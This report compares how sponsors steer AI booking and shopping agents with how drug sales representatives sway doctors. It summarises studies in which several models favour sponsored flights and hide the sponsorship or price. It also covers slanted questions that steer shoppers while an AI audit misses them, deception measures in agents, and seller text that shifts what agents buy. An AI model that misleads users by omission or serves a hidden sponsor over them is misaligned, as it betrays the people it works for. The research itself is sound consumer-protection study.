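Travel booking sites have a stronger version of this incentive because hotels and airlines pay them different commission rates, which makes some recommendations more profitable than others. Liu (2026) notes in *TourMart* that Booking, Trip.com and Expedia now offer conversational agents in place of ranked lists. A traveler looking at a list of ten hotels could be skeptical of the one marked as sponsored, but an agent that recommends only one hotel hides the other nine.

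A platform has less control over an agent that another company runs. It can't write that agent's system prompt, but it decides which products appear in the search results the agent reads, and in what order. A seller that buys a place near the top is paying to change the set of options, whether the shopper is a person or a model.

### Payments to tool operators

Agents also call outside tools, such as a price comparison service or a hotel search. Many do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which the agent sends a request to the tool's server and gets back text that goes into the model's context. The server's operator can put paid items in that text.

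Pouryousef and colleagues searched public MCP servers for ads in November 2026 and found them on well under 1%, so this is still a small business. Most of the ads they could trace to an operator were affiliate links, which carry a code that earns the operator a commission if the user buys. They counted 2,954 affiliate links on 97 servers and 197 sponsored items on nine.

An affiliate link may do no harm. The site wem3.ai, for example, earns a commission by wrapping its links to shops in a redirect, but it might well have returned the same shops without the commission. However, an operator that depends on affiliate commissions has a reason to leave out shops that don't pay them, and the omission would be invisible to both the model and the user. A sponsored item is more likely than an affiliate link to change the agent's choice, because the operator inserts it among the results or moves it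 up.

This route also works when the AI provider is honest. OpenAI can keep its own advertisers away from the system that writes answers, but if that system calls a tool whose operator takes money from sellers, the tool returns the paid items as search results.

### Drug advertising in AI tools for doctors

Drug companies advertise in AI tools that doctors consult. OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature, has given US doctors free access and sold advertising to drug and device makers. Pouryousef and colleagues' inventory of ad networks lists Doceree, which sells advertising aimed at doctors, as having a product that places ads on chat screens.

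The patient here depends on both the tool that informs the doctor and the doctor who chooses the treatment. An ad in such a tool has an advantage over a sales visit because it can appear while the doctor is deciding what to prescribe. Ads kept outside the tool's answers resemble ads in a medical journal. Payments that changed the answers could influence many more doctors than a sales representative's lunch does. The paid specialists in Agha and Zeltzer's study each influenced about 60 colleagues, while a popular reference tool could reach hundreds of thousands of doctors. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how these ads affect prescriptions, or a test of whether they change the answers.

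### Asking a model to favor a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested sponsorship instructions in the system prompt on 23 models from seven families. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant. In the system prompt, the researchers told it that the company earned extra commission from certain airlines and suggested that it prioritize them, but left the decision to the model. A user then asked for a flight on a given route and date. The model could recommend a cheap flight from a non-sponsoring airline or a sponsored flight at nearly twice the price. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random for each trial and ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

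Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, so the model only had to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative in nearly every trial, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94%, depending on the setting. The last two columns of the table come from this experiment and count only the replies that brought up the alternative.

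| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Didn't mention the sponsorship | Didn't mention the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0% |

The models misled mostly by omission, and Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. On average across the models, 65% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight left out the sponsorship, and 21% left out its price. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favorably than the requested one in 96% of cases, although the sponsored flight cost more and the choice of sponsor was effectively random. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did this and recommended the fewest sponsored flights of the five models, but it also mentioned the sponsorship least often.

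A third experiment used payday loans, which are short, very expensive and bad for most people who take them. The user was in financial trouble, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of its replies, so a model can follow some commercial instructions and decline others.

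The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the study shows only that models follow instructions, which is usually what their developers want. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, that a well-off traveler might gladly pay more for a better airline, and that no user in the study asked about sponsorship. The first point is right and important. The results show what a provider could do, and are no evidence that ChatGPT or Grok steers its users today. The point about quality is weaker. Models did recommend the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%, against 49% for poorer ones), but sponsors were chosen at random, so the sponsored airline was as likely to be the worse one. A model choosing only on quality and price would have picked it at most half the time. Not asking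 about sponsorship is also normal in medicine, where patients don't usually ask who paid for their doctor's lunch.

Wu and colleagues then looked at whether the amount of money mattered. They told the models the commission rate, which was 1%, 10% or 20%, and the user's funds, from $400 to $200,000, and fitted this equation to the choices:

log-odds of a sponsored recommendation = α + β(c₁ − c₂)/F + γ·r·c₂

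Here c₁ is the price of the cheap flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, F the user's funds and r the commission rate. The constant α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the extra cost to this user, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. So γ corresponds to w, the weight on payments in the formula from the first section.

Most models had a high α and a clear β, but γ was less consistent and often close to zero. Once the system prompt had asked them to favor an airline, many models' recommendations barely changed whether the company earned a 1% or a 20% commission. Doctors who receive more payments from a company, by contrast, tend to prescribe more of its drugs. Some of this difference may be an artifact, since a model that nearly always recommends the sponsor can't respond much to a higher commission.

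When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended fewer sponsored flights, though many still recommended them at rates well above zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended them more, often over 90% of the time. A request from the user may work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on twelve models and found that a short addition to the user's prompt overcame the models' bias toward sponsored flights.

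### Telling the agent whom it works for

An AI agent may favor a sponsor without being instructed to if it can infer what its employer wants. In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied whom the agent worked for. Agents usually choose a product less often when it is labeled "Sponsored". According to a summary by Pouryousef and colleagues, this penalty weakened when the agent was told in its system prompt that it worked for a booking platform.

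A weaker penalty is a modest effect, and it doesn't mean the agents came to prefer sponsored products. It matters because a statement of this kind looks harmless. A company could truthfully describe its agent as the booking site's assistant, never mention sponsors, and still get somewhat more sponsored bookings. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve along with the user's. In Wadi and Ma's experiment, the system prompt identified one of these, the booking site.

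### Influence through the agent's questions

Asking good questions usually helps an agent make better choices, but it also gives a provider a way to help a sponsor. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, illustrates this with two pairs of headphones. Pair A costs $103 and scores 9 out of 10 on one quality, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life. Pair B costs $114 and scores 4, 10 and 6 on the same three measures. Suppose B's seller is the sponsor and the agent asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?"

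A shopper who cares mainly about the first quality, A's strong point, but a little more about comfort than about the battery will truthfully answer "comfort". Given that answer, the agent sensibly recommends B, but on Li's scale B is worth 0.525 to this shopper and A is worth 0.760. A shopper who cares mostly about comfort, for whom B really is better, would give the same answer and get the same recommendation, so someone reading the conversation could not tell the two shoppers apart.

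Li tested this by having OpenAI's gpt-6-sol write questions for a simulated shopper, which had fixed preferences and answered honestly. A separate recommender, which had no information about sponsorship, picked a product. The questioner's instructions came in three versions. The first was neutral. The second mentioned that the platform benefited from one product but told the questioner to remain helpful. The third explicitly told it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's.

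Across 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% of the time after slanted questions. The slanted questions left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. Merely mentioning the platform's benefit left the rate of sponsored choices at 40%. A second language model made the same 120 choices from the same questions and answers, and the slanted questions skewed the results to a similar degree when a simple statistical formula replaced the language model. The problem was therefore in the information and would have affected any reasonable recommender.

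An audit that checks only whether a recommendation fits the conversation would miss this kind of influence. Li had another model review 20 of the slanted conversations, and it rated all 20 recommendations consistent with what the shopper had said, including five that were clearly poor choices. The model detected the problem when Li asked it separately whether the questions had covered the main tradeoff.

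The products and preferences in Li's study are artificial and all follow one template, so the 30-point rise can't be used to predict the effect on real shoppers. However, Perplexity, an AI search company, has sold something similar, called "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions". It has reportedly phased them out, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026).

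### The same traveler, with and without a sales message

Liu's *TourMart* is meant for auditors who want to know how much a particular booking agent steers its customers. One language model plays the booking site's agent and writes a message recommending a travel package, with instructions that make it aware of the commission. A second model plays the traveler. It reads the message and rates how well the package seems to fit, how far to trust it, how risky it is and how urgent the decision feels. A fixed rule then turns those ratings into a decision. The traveler accepts if

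(u − p) + e ≥ τ

where u is what the package is worth to the traveler, p is its price, τ is the traveler's threshold for accepting, and e is the effect of the message, calculated from the four ratings. In the main test Liu capped e at 5% of the traveler's budget. For someone with $2,000 to spend, a persuasive message can add at most $100 to the apparent value of the package. It can rescue a package that falls $60 short of the threshold but not one that falls $150 short.

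The same traveler then considers the same package after reading a plain list of facts about it, so any difference in the decision must come from the message. Liu ran 143 such pairs. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the traveler, the acceptance rate was 7.69 percentage points higher after the sales message than after the plain facts, a difference of 11 acceptances. The reported p-value of 0.003 is consistent with 12 travelers accepting only after the sales message and one accepting only after the plain facts, a split that would be unlikely by chance.

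With a smaller Llama model as the traveler, the difference was 3.5 points, which could have been due to chance. In a longer run of 270 pairs, the difference was 2.96 points and statistically significant.

A company would mislead if it reported its result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions, as Liu suggests it could. All the pairs were close calls, picked because a message could tip them, and ordinary sessions would include many travelers whom no message could sway. The test also measures how often a traveler accepts a package, not whether the agent would have picked a different one without the commission.

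Another weakness of the comparison is that the sales message differs from the list of facts in tone as well as motive. An enthusiastic message from an agent with no commission might have raised acceptances just as much. To isolate the payment's effect, an auditor would compare messages from two agents whose instructions differ only in the commission. The pairing is still a good idea, and better than anything available to researchers who study doctors, because they can't show the same doctor the same patient twice, once with a free lunch and once without.

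Real travelers may also react differently from a language model. *The Illusion of Choice* compared people and AI agents that relied on an assistant whose operator had tampered with its sources and told it to slant the evidence. The manipulation reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points and the agents' by up to 28. A simulated traveler could therefore understate the effect on a real one. Liu's booking agent was also poor at selling. It was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and it hedged so much that a classifier counted 55.9% of its messages as refusals.

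### Which models researchers have tested

AI companies replace their models faster than researchers can test them. The newest models Wu and colleagues tested date from late 2025, and their makers have since released successors. Liu used small open models that a large booking site probably wouldn't choose. Li used the much more recent gpt-6-sol, but it wrote questions for only 40 cases.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 477 everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or paying a bill. Each task put the agent under one of six kinds of pressure, including sponsorship of certain options. The researchers, several of whom work at eBay, checked whether the agent's report to the user matched what it had done. They found no deception by Claude Opus 5 in the runs they could judge, little by GPT-6 Astra, and the most by Gemini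 3.1 Pro. These results are encouraging about the honesty of some newer models, but the totals combine sponsorship with other pressures, such as corrupted files. An agent can also favor a sponsor's product and truthfully report buying it. None of these experiments shows how often the leading models of December 2026 would recommend a sponsored flight at twice the price.

### Obedience and bias

A model may favor a sponsor because its operator told it to, in which case deleting the instruction should end the effect. It may also have a preference of its own, which would appear without any instruction. The experiments on sponsorship mostly measure how well models follow instructions. In Li's test, telling the model about the platform's interest had no effect until the model was also told what to do about it, and in Wu and colleagues' test, the size of the commission often made little difference.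 But instructions don't explain all of the results. The same suggestion produced sponsored recommendations 28% of the time in one model and 83% in another, and Grok praised the sponsor's flight without being asked to.

AI coding agents can favor their maker's products without being instructed to. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* looked at which company's AI service a coding agent builds into a program when it has a free choice. Anthropic's Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's essentially every time. When the instructions described the other company's service as better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude kept choosing Anthropic's at about the same rate. Each model may simply know its maker's products best, but the maker still gets the business without paying anyone or writing an instruction.

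A company lunch can bias a cardiologist toward prescribing Xarelto without anyone ordering it, and the cardiologist may sincerely believe that the lunch made no difference. With an AI agent, the provider's employees who write the system prompt and choose the training data are in the doctor's position. They could come to think well of the products that fund their salaries, for the same reasons that doctors do.

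A provider's training decisions could give its model a bias that works much like a doctor's. If the provider trained its agent to repeat the sales that had earned the most commission, the agent might learn to prefer certain sellers without any instruction in its system prompt. If a user asked whether anyone had paid for its recommendation, the agent could truthfully answer that it had no information about any payment. Wu and colleagues mention training as another way to make a model favor sponsors, but they tested only prompts, as did Liu and Li.

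## What sales representatives tell doctors and leave out

Most of what drug sales representatives tell doctors is accurate, but they seldom mention a drug's serious side effects. Doctors are often satisfied with the information and ready to prescribe the drug after the visit.

### Why doctors rely on the seller

A family doctor treats dozens of conditions and has a few minutes for each patient. To judge a new drug properly, the doctor would have to find the trials, read them and compare the drug with older ones. The manufacturer has already done this work and will send a sales representative to summarize it for free. In Canada, representatives made about 3.7 million visits in 2015, according to *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals*.

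Many doctors try to limit how much they rely on these visits. *What impact does pharmaceutical promotion have on attitudes and knowledge?* (Norris, Herxheimer and colleagues, 2005), a review for the World Health Organization and the campaign group Health Action International, describes survey research in which British doctors said they heard about new drugs from representatives and commercial directories but used professional sources to decide whether the drugs worked. Doctors who practiced alone were more likely to use representatives for that decision too. Some doctors have few alternatives. *Blurring the boundaries* (Mintzes, 1998) reports a survey in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in which 95% of doctors got information on new drugs from manufacturers and 42% got any from regulators.

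Doctors also commonly protect themselves by being skeptical of sales talk, as Therapeutics Initiative's *Is prescribing information from sales representatives balanced?* (2014) notes. Skepticism helps against exaggeration but does little about omission. Suppose a new drug gives a patient 10 units of benefit and 5 units of harm from side effects, for a net benefit of 5, while an older drug has a net benefit of 7. A doctor who hears only about the new drug's benefits might mark them down from 10 to 8 and would still choose it. The patient would be 2 units worse off than with the older drug, even though the representative said nothing false and the doctor didn't fully believe the sales talk.

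### Audits of sales talks

*The Accuracy of Drug Information From Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives* (Ziegler, Lew and Singer, 1995) analyzed 13 presentations at a university teaching hospital. It counted a statement as inaccurate only if it contradicted the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a standard guide to drugs, or the material that the representative quoted or handed out. Of 106 statements, 12 (11%) were inaccurate, and all 12 favored the promoted drug. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since careless mistakes would sometimes make a drug look worse. All 15 statements about competitors' drugs were accurate, and none was favorable.

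Of the 27 doctors who had attended the talks, only seven recalled hearing a false statement, and ten said that information from representatives influenced their prescribing. Some of the others may have noticed an error but forgotten it by the time of the survey. The study is small and more than 30 years old. Its test was also lenient, because a talk that left out every known side effect would have passed.

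Mintzes, Lexchin and colleagues (2013), in *Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives and Patient Safety*, directly measured what representatives leave out. They randomly sampled primary care doctors in Vancouver, Montreal, Sacramento and Toulouse and invited those who normally saw representatives, excluding members of groups critical of drug promotion. The 255 doctors who took part filled in a questionnaire right after each visit and reported on 1,692 promotions. To meet the study's low standard for "minimally adequate safety information", a representative had to mention at least one approved use, one common side effect, one serious side effect and one contraindication (a reason not to give the drug to a particular patient). The representative also had to avoid mentioning unapproved uses or claiming without qualification that the drug was safe.

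Only about 29 of the 1,692 promotions (1.7%) met this standard. Representatives mentioned a serious side effect in 5% to 6% of promotions, although 45% of promotions were for drugs with a "black box" warning, which US regulators reserve for serious risks. A quarter of the promotions were for drugs the doctor had never prescribed. Therapeutics Initiative adds that representatives mentioned no harms in more than half of those. The doctors still rated the scientific information good or excellent in 54% of promotions and said they were ready to prescribe in 64%.

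Canada, France and the United States all require representatives to mention harms as well as benefits. France has the strictest standards, and representatives in Toulouse mentioned some harm in 61% of promotions, compared with 39% in Sacramento and 34% in the Canadian cities. But they mentioned serious harm as rarely as representatives in North America did, and they made unqualified safety claims more often. The French rules apparently got companies to mention side effects more often, but mostly the less serious ones.

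Mintzes and colleagues relied on the doctors' memories. A doctor may have missed or forgotten a warning, though a warning the doctor can't recall a few minutes later is unlikely to protect a patient. Recordings also support the result. With everyone's consent, Libby Roughead recorded 16 sales talks in which representatives presented 64 drugs to Australian family doctors. According to Mintzes, the representatives mentioned side effects for just over a quarter of the drugs and never mentioned a contraindication. They made factual errors in 13 of the 64 presentations, even though they knew they were being recorded.

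Drug companies' written material is not much better. Stryer and Bero examined items that companies had sent to medical practices and found that 42% broke at least one US rule on drug promotion and 35% lacked a fair balance between benefits and risks. Only 3% discussed other treatments, according to the consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter in JGIM on Drug Promotion* (1996).

Citing published research doesn't solve the problem unless someone checks the citations. In work summarized by AudiologyOnline, investigators compared 102 advertising claims with the studies cited for them and found that 44% of the claims were unsupported. Most often, the advertisement recommended the drug for different patients from those in the study. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* describes the same practice in sales talks. Opioid makers applied findings about addiction in patients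 treated for short-term pain to patients with chronic pain, who take the drugs for much longer. Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, sent its representatives a template letter for answering doctors' concerns about addiction, and the letter misstated how long patients in the cited study had taken opioids.

### The same result in different words

Even a complete and accurate statement can mislead through framing, the choice of how to express a fact. Suppose 2% of patients with some condition have a heart attack within five years, and a drug lowers this to 1%. The relative reduction is 50%, so a representative can say that the drug halves the risk. The absolute reduction is 1 percentage point. The number needed to treat is therefore 1/0.01 = 100, meaning that 100 patients have to take the drug for five years to spare one of them a heart attack.

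The relative figure leaves out how common heart attacks were to begin with:

| Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Patients treated to spare one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 10 points | 10 |
| 2% | 1% | 50% | 1 point | 100 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1 point | 1,000 |

A seller can also describe benefits as relative changes in risk and harms as absolute changes. If the drug in the second row raises the risk of serious bleeding from 0.5% to 1%, a representative can truthfully say that it halves the risk of a heart attack while bleeding rises by just half a percentage point. In absolute terms, treating 200 patients prevents two heart attacks and causes one serious bleed.

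Many doctors are more inclined to treat when a benefit is presented as a relative change rather than an absolute one. *Absolutely Relative* (Forrow, Taylor and Arnold, 1992) gave doctors the same trial results in both forms. For a blood pressure treatment, 46% of the doctors answered differently depending on the form, and about nine in ten of those were more inclined to treat after reading the relative figure. *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 35 studies of health professionals and members of the public. Relative reductions were more persuasive than absolute ones by 0.66 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, although people understood the two about equally well. Most of this research used hypothetical decisions, so it shows a change in inclination but not how many actual prescriptions follow.

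Relative figures can be useful because a drug often cuts risk by a similar proportion in different patients. A doctor who knows that a drug halves the risk can work out that it would lower a patient's risk from 20% to 10%. But this requires the original numbers, and Stryer and Bero found that only 0.6% of the promotional items reported any.

### Where doctors think their beliefs come from

Avorn, Chen and Hartley (1982) surveyed 85 Boston doctors to test whether doctors know how much they rely on promotion. The survey covered two kinds of drug for which advertisements contradicted the research. Companies promoted cerebral vasodilators, drugs meant to improve blood flow in the brain, for senile dementia without scientific evidence that they helped. Research had found the other drug, the painkiller propoxyphene, barely effective. Most of the doctors said that they relied mainly on academic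 sources and that advertisements and representatives had minimal influence on them. *Efficacy and Cost-containment in Hospital Pharmacotherapy* (Soumerai and Avorn, 1984) reports that their beliefs about both drugs nevertheless matched the commercial message. Of the doctors who thought vasodilators worked, 48% said that science influenced them more than promotion did.

This clever design doesn't establish that promotion caused the doctors' beliefs. Norris and colleagues point out that the blood-flow theory of dementia was once respectable, so some doctors may have learned it in medical school and kept believing it. The doctors rated their own training and clinical experience above both journals and advertising. In a later survey of 332 English family doctors about four drugs, 77% held the commercial view of one drug, but 55%, 28% and 13% held it of the others. Norris and colleagues suggest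 that a better test would ask about a treatment with strong evidence and almost no advertising, such as the cheap salt and sugar solution that treats dehydration from diarrhea. If doctors neglected that too, while crediting journals for their choices, lessons from medical school would be a less likely explanation.

### Effects on prescribing

*Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 58 studies of what doctors prescribe after receiving information from drug companies, excluding studies of gifts and samples. Of 29 studies of representatives' visits, 17 found more prescribing of the promoted drug and none found less. The other 12 had mixed results or found no clear association. Ten studies measured the quality of prescribing, and nine found it was worse or no different after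 contact with company information. The reviewers also asked the companies' Australian subsidiaries for evidence. The companies supplied 62 references, of which two met the review's criteria, and the reviewers already had both.

Most of these studies, like those on payments, can't establish cause. The Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* argues that doctors who already like a drug may seek out its representative, and 24 of the 58 studies compared doctors at only one point in time. Spurling and colleagues acknowledge that company information may sometimes improve prescribing, but they found no net improvement and advise doctors to avoid such information.

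A speaker's choice of subject can matter as much as any claim he makes. An academic who was also a drug company executive gave a hospital talk on Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Cheap oral antibiotics are enough for mild cases, but the company made an expensive injected drug that suits some severe ones. None of the 22 trainees who attended chose suitable oral antibiotics for a mild case, compared with 21% of the 53 who did not attend. Attendees were also more likely to choose the company's drug for a patient with a serious heart complication, for whom it was the right choice. The speaker had never recommended the drug for mild cases, but the researchers suspected that the extra time he spent on rare, late complications had made the whole disease seem more dangerous. Most attendees said they hadn't realized he worked for a drug company, although the hospital had said so when introducing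 him.

### Choosing what to tell each doctor

Drug companies use prescription records to decide what to tell doctors, as well as which doctors to visit. According to the Public Interest Network (2012), the records show representatives which classes, forms and dosages of drugs each doctor prescribes, and companies often buy them without the doctor's knowledge. A representative who knows that a doctor prescribes a rival blood pressure drug can talk about that drug's side effects. A colleague who already favors the company's drug may instead hear about a second use for it. Both talks can be accurate, and neither doctor is likely to find out what the other heard.

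Some governments have tried to stop the trade in these records. Mintzes reports that British Columbia banned it in 1996 because 300 pharmacies had been selling prescriptions with doctors' names on them to IMS, a market research company. In 2007 Vermont barred pharmacies from selling such records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. Data firms and drug companies sued.

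The US Supreme Court struck down the Vermont law by six votes to three in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion held that the First Amendment protects speech used in drug marketing. Because Vermont let researchers and others use the same records, the majority concluded that the law singled out marketers because of their message. The state's fear that representatives were too persuasive could not justify that restriction. The three dissenters, led by Justice Stephen Breyer, saw the law as ordinary regulation of commerce. The majority suggested that a state might have a stronger case if it protected privacy by restricting the records for nearly every purpose. A narrow ban on targeted marketing is therefore harder to defend in the United States than a broad privacy law.

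### Whether detailing mainly informs

The drug industry says its representatives help patients get the right drugs by telling doctors about benefits and risks. If detailing works by informing doctors, representatives should also be able to change prescribing with facts that don't help sales. Spurling and colleagues describe several attempts to do this. A regulator made the main manufacturer of propoxyphene send its representatives to warn doctors about the drug's dangers, but use kept falling at about 8% a year, the same rate as before. In a British trial with 79 family doctors, a health authority had representatives recommend a cheaper ulcer drug, with no detectable effect. However, the doctors got only one visit and the comparison group was still seeing ordinary representatives, so an effect could have gone unnoticed.

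Marquardt and Ryan (2024), in *The Role of Information in Pharmaceutical Advertising*, first issued as a working paper by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separate information from persuasion with a model. A doctor's inclination to prescribe a drug is

u = θD + μ − ψσ²

where D is 1 if a representative has visited and 0 otherwise, μ is the doctor's estimate of the drug's quality, σ² is the uncertainty of that estimate and ψ is the doctor's dislike of uncertainty. Information works by changing μ and σ². Everything else about the visit, such as loyalty to the brand, goes into θ. The estimate moves toward the representative's message by

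change in μ = [σ₀²/(σ₀² + σₘ²)] × (message − μ₀)

where μ₀ and σ₀² are the estimate and uncertainty before the visit, and σₘ² is the unreliability of the message. Say two doctors rate a drug at 6, the message puts it at 10, and σₘ² is 4. A doctor new to the drug, with σ₀² = 4, moves halfway and now rates it at 8. A doctor who knows the drug well, with σ₀² = 1, moves a fifth of the way, to 6.8.

If sales visits work mainly by informing doctors, they should most affect doctors who have little experience with the drug or too low an opinion of it, and each repeat visit should have less effect. Marquardt and Ryan tested these predictions on eight heavily promoted new drugs for lung disease, diabetes, mental illness and osteoporosis, using Medicare prescriptions from 2013 to 2019. Like Grennan and colleagues, they used variation in visits caused by conflict-of-interest rules at academic medical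 centers.

Marquardt and Ryan found that doctors responded more strongly to detailing if they had more experience of a drug or already prescribed more of it than experts did for similar patients. Companies seemed to know this. For all eight drugs, they preferred to visit experienced prescribers, and they strongly favored doctors they had visited before over those who might have learned something new. Marquardt and Ryan conclude that learning is not the main way detailing works, though they can't rule out that some occurs.

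The data record a visit only if the company paid for something, usually a meal, so θ includes any effect of the meal. For some drugs, other studies also support the view that visits inform doctors. Marquardt and Ryan cite Shapiro's work suggesting that visits taught doctors about the milder side effects of some antipsychotics, and a study by Huang and colleagues in which visits for statins reduced prescriptions to patients who shouldn't take them. They also cite Lawler and Skira, who found that visits for Chantix, a drug that helps people stop smoking, increased after US regulators removed its black box warning. Three of the studies in Spurling and colleagues' review found diminishing returns to promotion, as we would expect if doctors were learning from it.

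Detailing probably informs doctors when the news is good for the company. The maker of the safest drug in a class has good reason to talk about safety, as did the maker of Chantix once the warning was gone. The statin result is harder to explain this way. Still, given this evidence and the audits, it is unsafe to assume that a representative will mention what matters most to the patient.

### An intermediary that reads sellers' text

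An intermediary that depends on material written by sellers will probably overrate their products, even if nobody pays it and every sentence in the material is true. Most of the error should come from omissions, so checking each statement against a reliable source will catch only a small part of it. It is better to start from a fixed list of questions and treat a missing answer as a warning. Mintzes reprints a form that doctors can hand to representatives, with questions about rare but serious side effects, drug interactions and the cost of a course of treatment. Few doctors have time to use such a form for every drug, but an AI purchasing agent could use one for every product it considers, and open the references too, if its provider will pay for the extra computing.

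The size of the effect is harder to predict. In the few studies that Spurling and colleagues could pool, visits and meetings had an odds ratio of 2.34 for prescribing the promoted drug. For advertisements and other passive material it was 1.24, which could be due to chance. An AI agent reads text and has no relationship with a representative, so if Marquardt and Ryan are right about brand loyalty, sellers lose much of what influences doctors. But an agent has to read the listing to do its job, whereas a doctor can throw away a mailed advertisement unread.

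Sellers could target AI agents in almost the same way that sales representatives target doctors. A shop's website can show different text to different visitors, so a seller that knows which agent is reading, or what its user bought last year, could show each agent a different selection of true facts.

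## How product wording and placement move AI agents

A seller can change which product an AI agent picks by adding one sentence to a listing or by getting the listing moved up the page. In controlled tests, claims of high sales or expert approval made some models accept a price more than 10% higher, while "only a few left in stock" had almost no effect. The same sentence can make one model more likely to pick a product and another less likely, and most of the published tests used models that their makers have since replaced.

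### A shop with shuffled listings

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES, where an agent sees eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste, and buys one. The program shuffles the products' positions from trial to trial, varies their prices, ratings and review counts, and assigns badges at random. Each badge marks a product as sponsored, scarce or the platform's "Overall Pick". Because the badges are random, better products are no more likely to have one, so any change in sales comes from the badge itself.

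In simplified form, the researchers describe a product's appeal to the agent as

U = position + badge + a·ln(price) + b·rating + c·ln(reviews) + product + error

and assume that the agent buys the product with the highest U. In this kind of model, adding x to U multiplies the odds of a purchase by eˣ. For Claude Sonnet 4 the Overall Pick badge adds 1.06, and e to the power 1.06 is about 2.9. A product that the model would otherwise buy 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The badge raises the odds to 0.32, which is a 24% chance.

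The table shows what happens to a product that starts at 10%:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Scarcity badge | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The scarcity results for Claude and GPT-4.1 could be due to chance, but Gemini clearly avoided the scarce product.

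Dividing a badge's effect by the effect of price gives the price change that would offset the badge. With the Overall Pick badge, a product could cost 92% more and still sell as well to Claude Sonnet 4. The figure was 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini. The sponsored badge reduced sales, and a seller would have to cut its price by 8% to 14% to make up for it.

Sponsorship may still be worth buying, because paid placement also moves a product up the page. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving from the second row to the first helped a product about as much as halving its price, which far outweighed the badge's penalty. For Gemini, the move offset only a 17% price increase, and the badge would cancel most of that benefit. Later versions of the experiment added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and agents still penalized sponsored products and rewarded the platform's picks.

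Sellers control their product descriptions but not the Overall Pick badge. In another experiment in the same shop, a model acting for one randomly chosen seller received the page and every competitor's market share, then rewrote its own product's description under instructions not to invent features. The researchers ran the same 200 trials before and after the rewrite, with the same shuffles. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when the buyer was Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 when it was GPT-4.1.

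Those averages come from a few big successes. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points, and another raised a phone case's share of Gemini's by 23.6 points. The seller's model had only one try at each product. A real seller could keep trying and publish the version that worked.

### Seventeen models and thirty people

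*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) included human shoppers to compare with the agents, which ACES did not. Its software, ABxLab, intercepts a shopping site's pages and alters them before the agent reads them. The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must put one product in the cart. In some trials, one page has an extra line under the product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!"

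Cherep and colleagues tested ten such lines with each of 50 pairs of products, placing the line on the first product, on the second, and on neither, which made 1,500 trials per model. They then repeated the experiment with pairs that had the same rating, and again with those pairs set to the same price. They tested seventeen models and, including some follow-up experiments on six of them, ran more than 80,000 trials. Thirty people recruited online split the same 1,500 trials among themselves, but only for the ordinary pairs, in which ratings and prices could differ.

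The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage-point change in the chance of choosing a product. Two of the ten lines were discouraging (one warned that the product can't be returned), so their effects are included in the averages with the sign reversed.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Added line, ordinary pairs | Added line, same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.9 | not tested |
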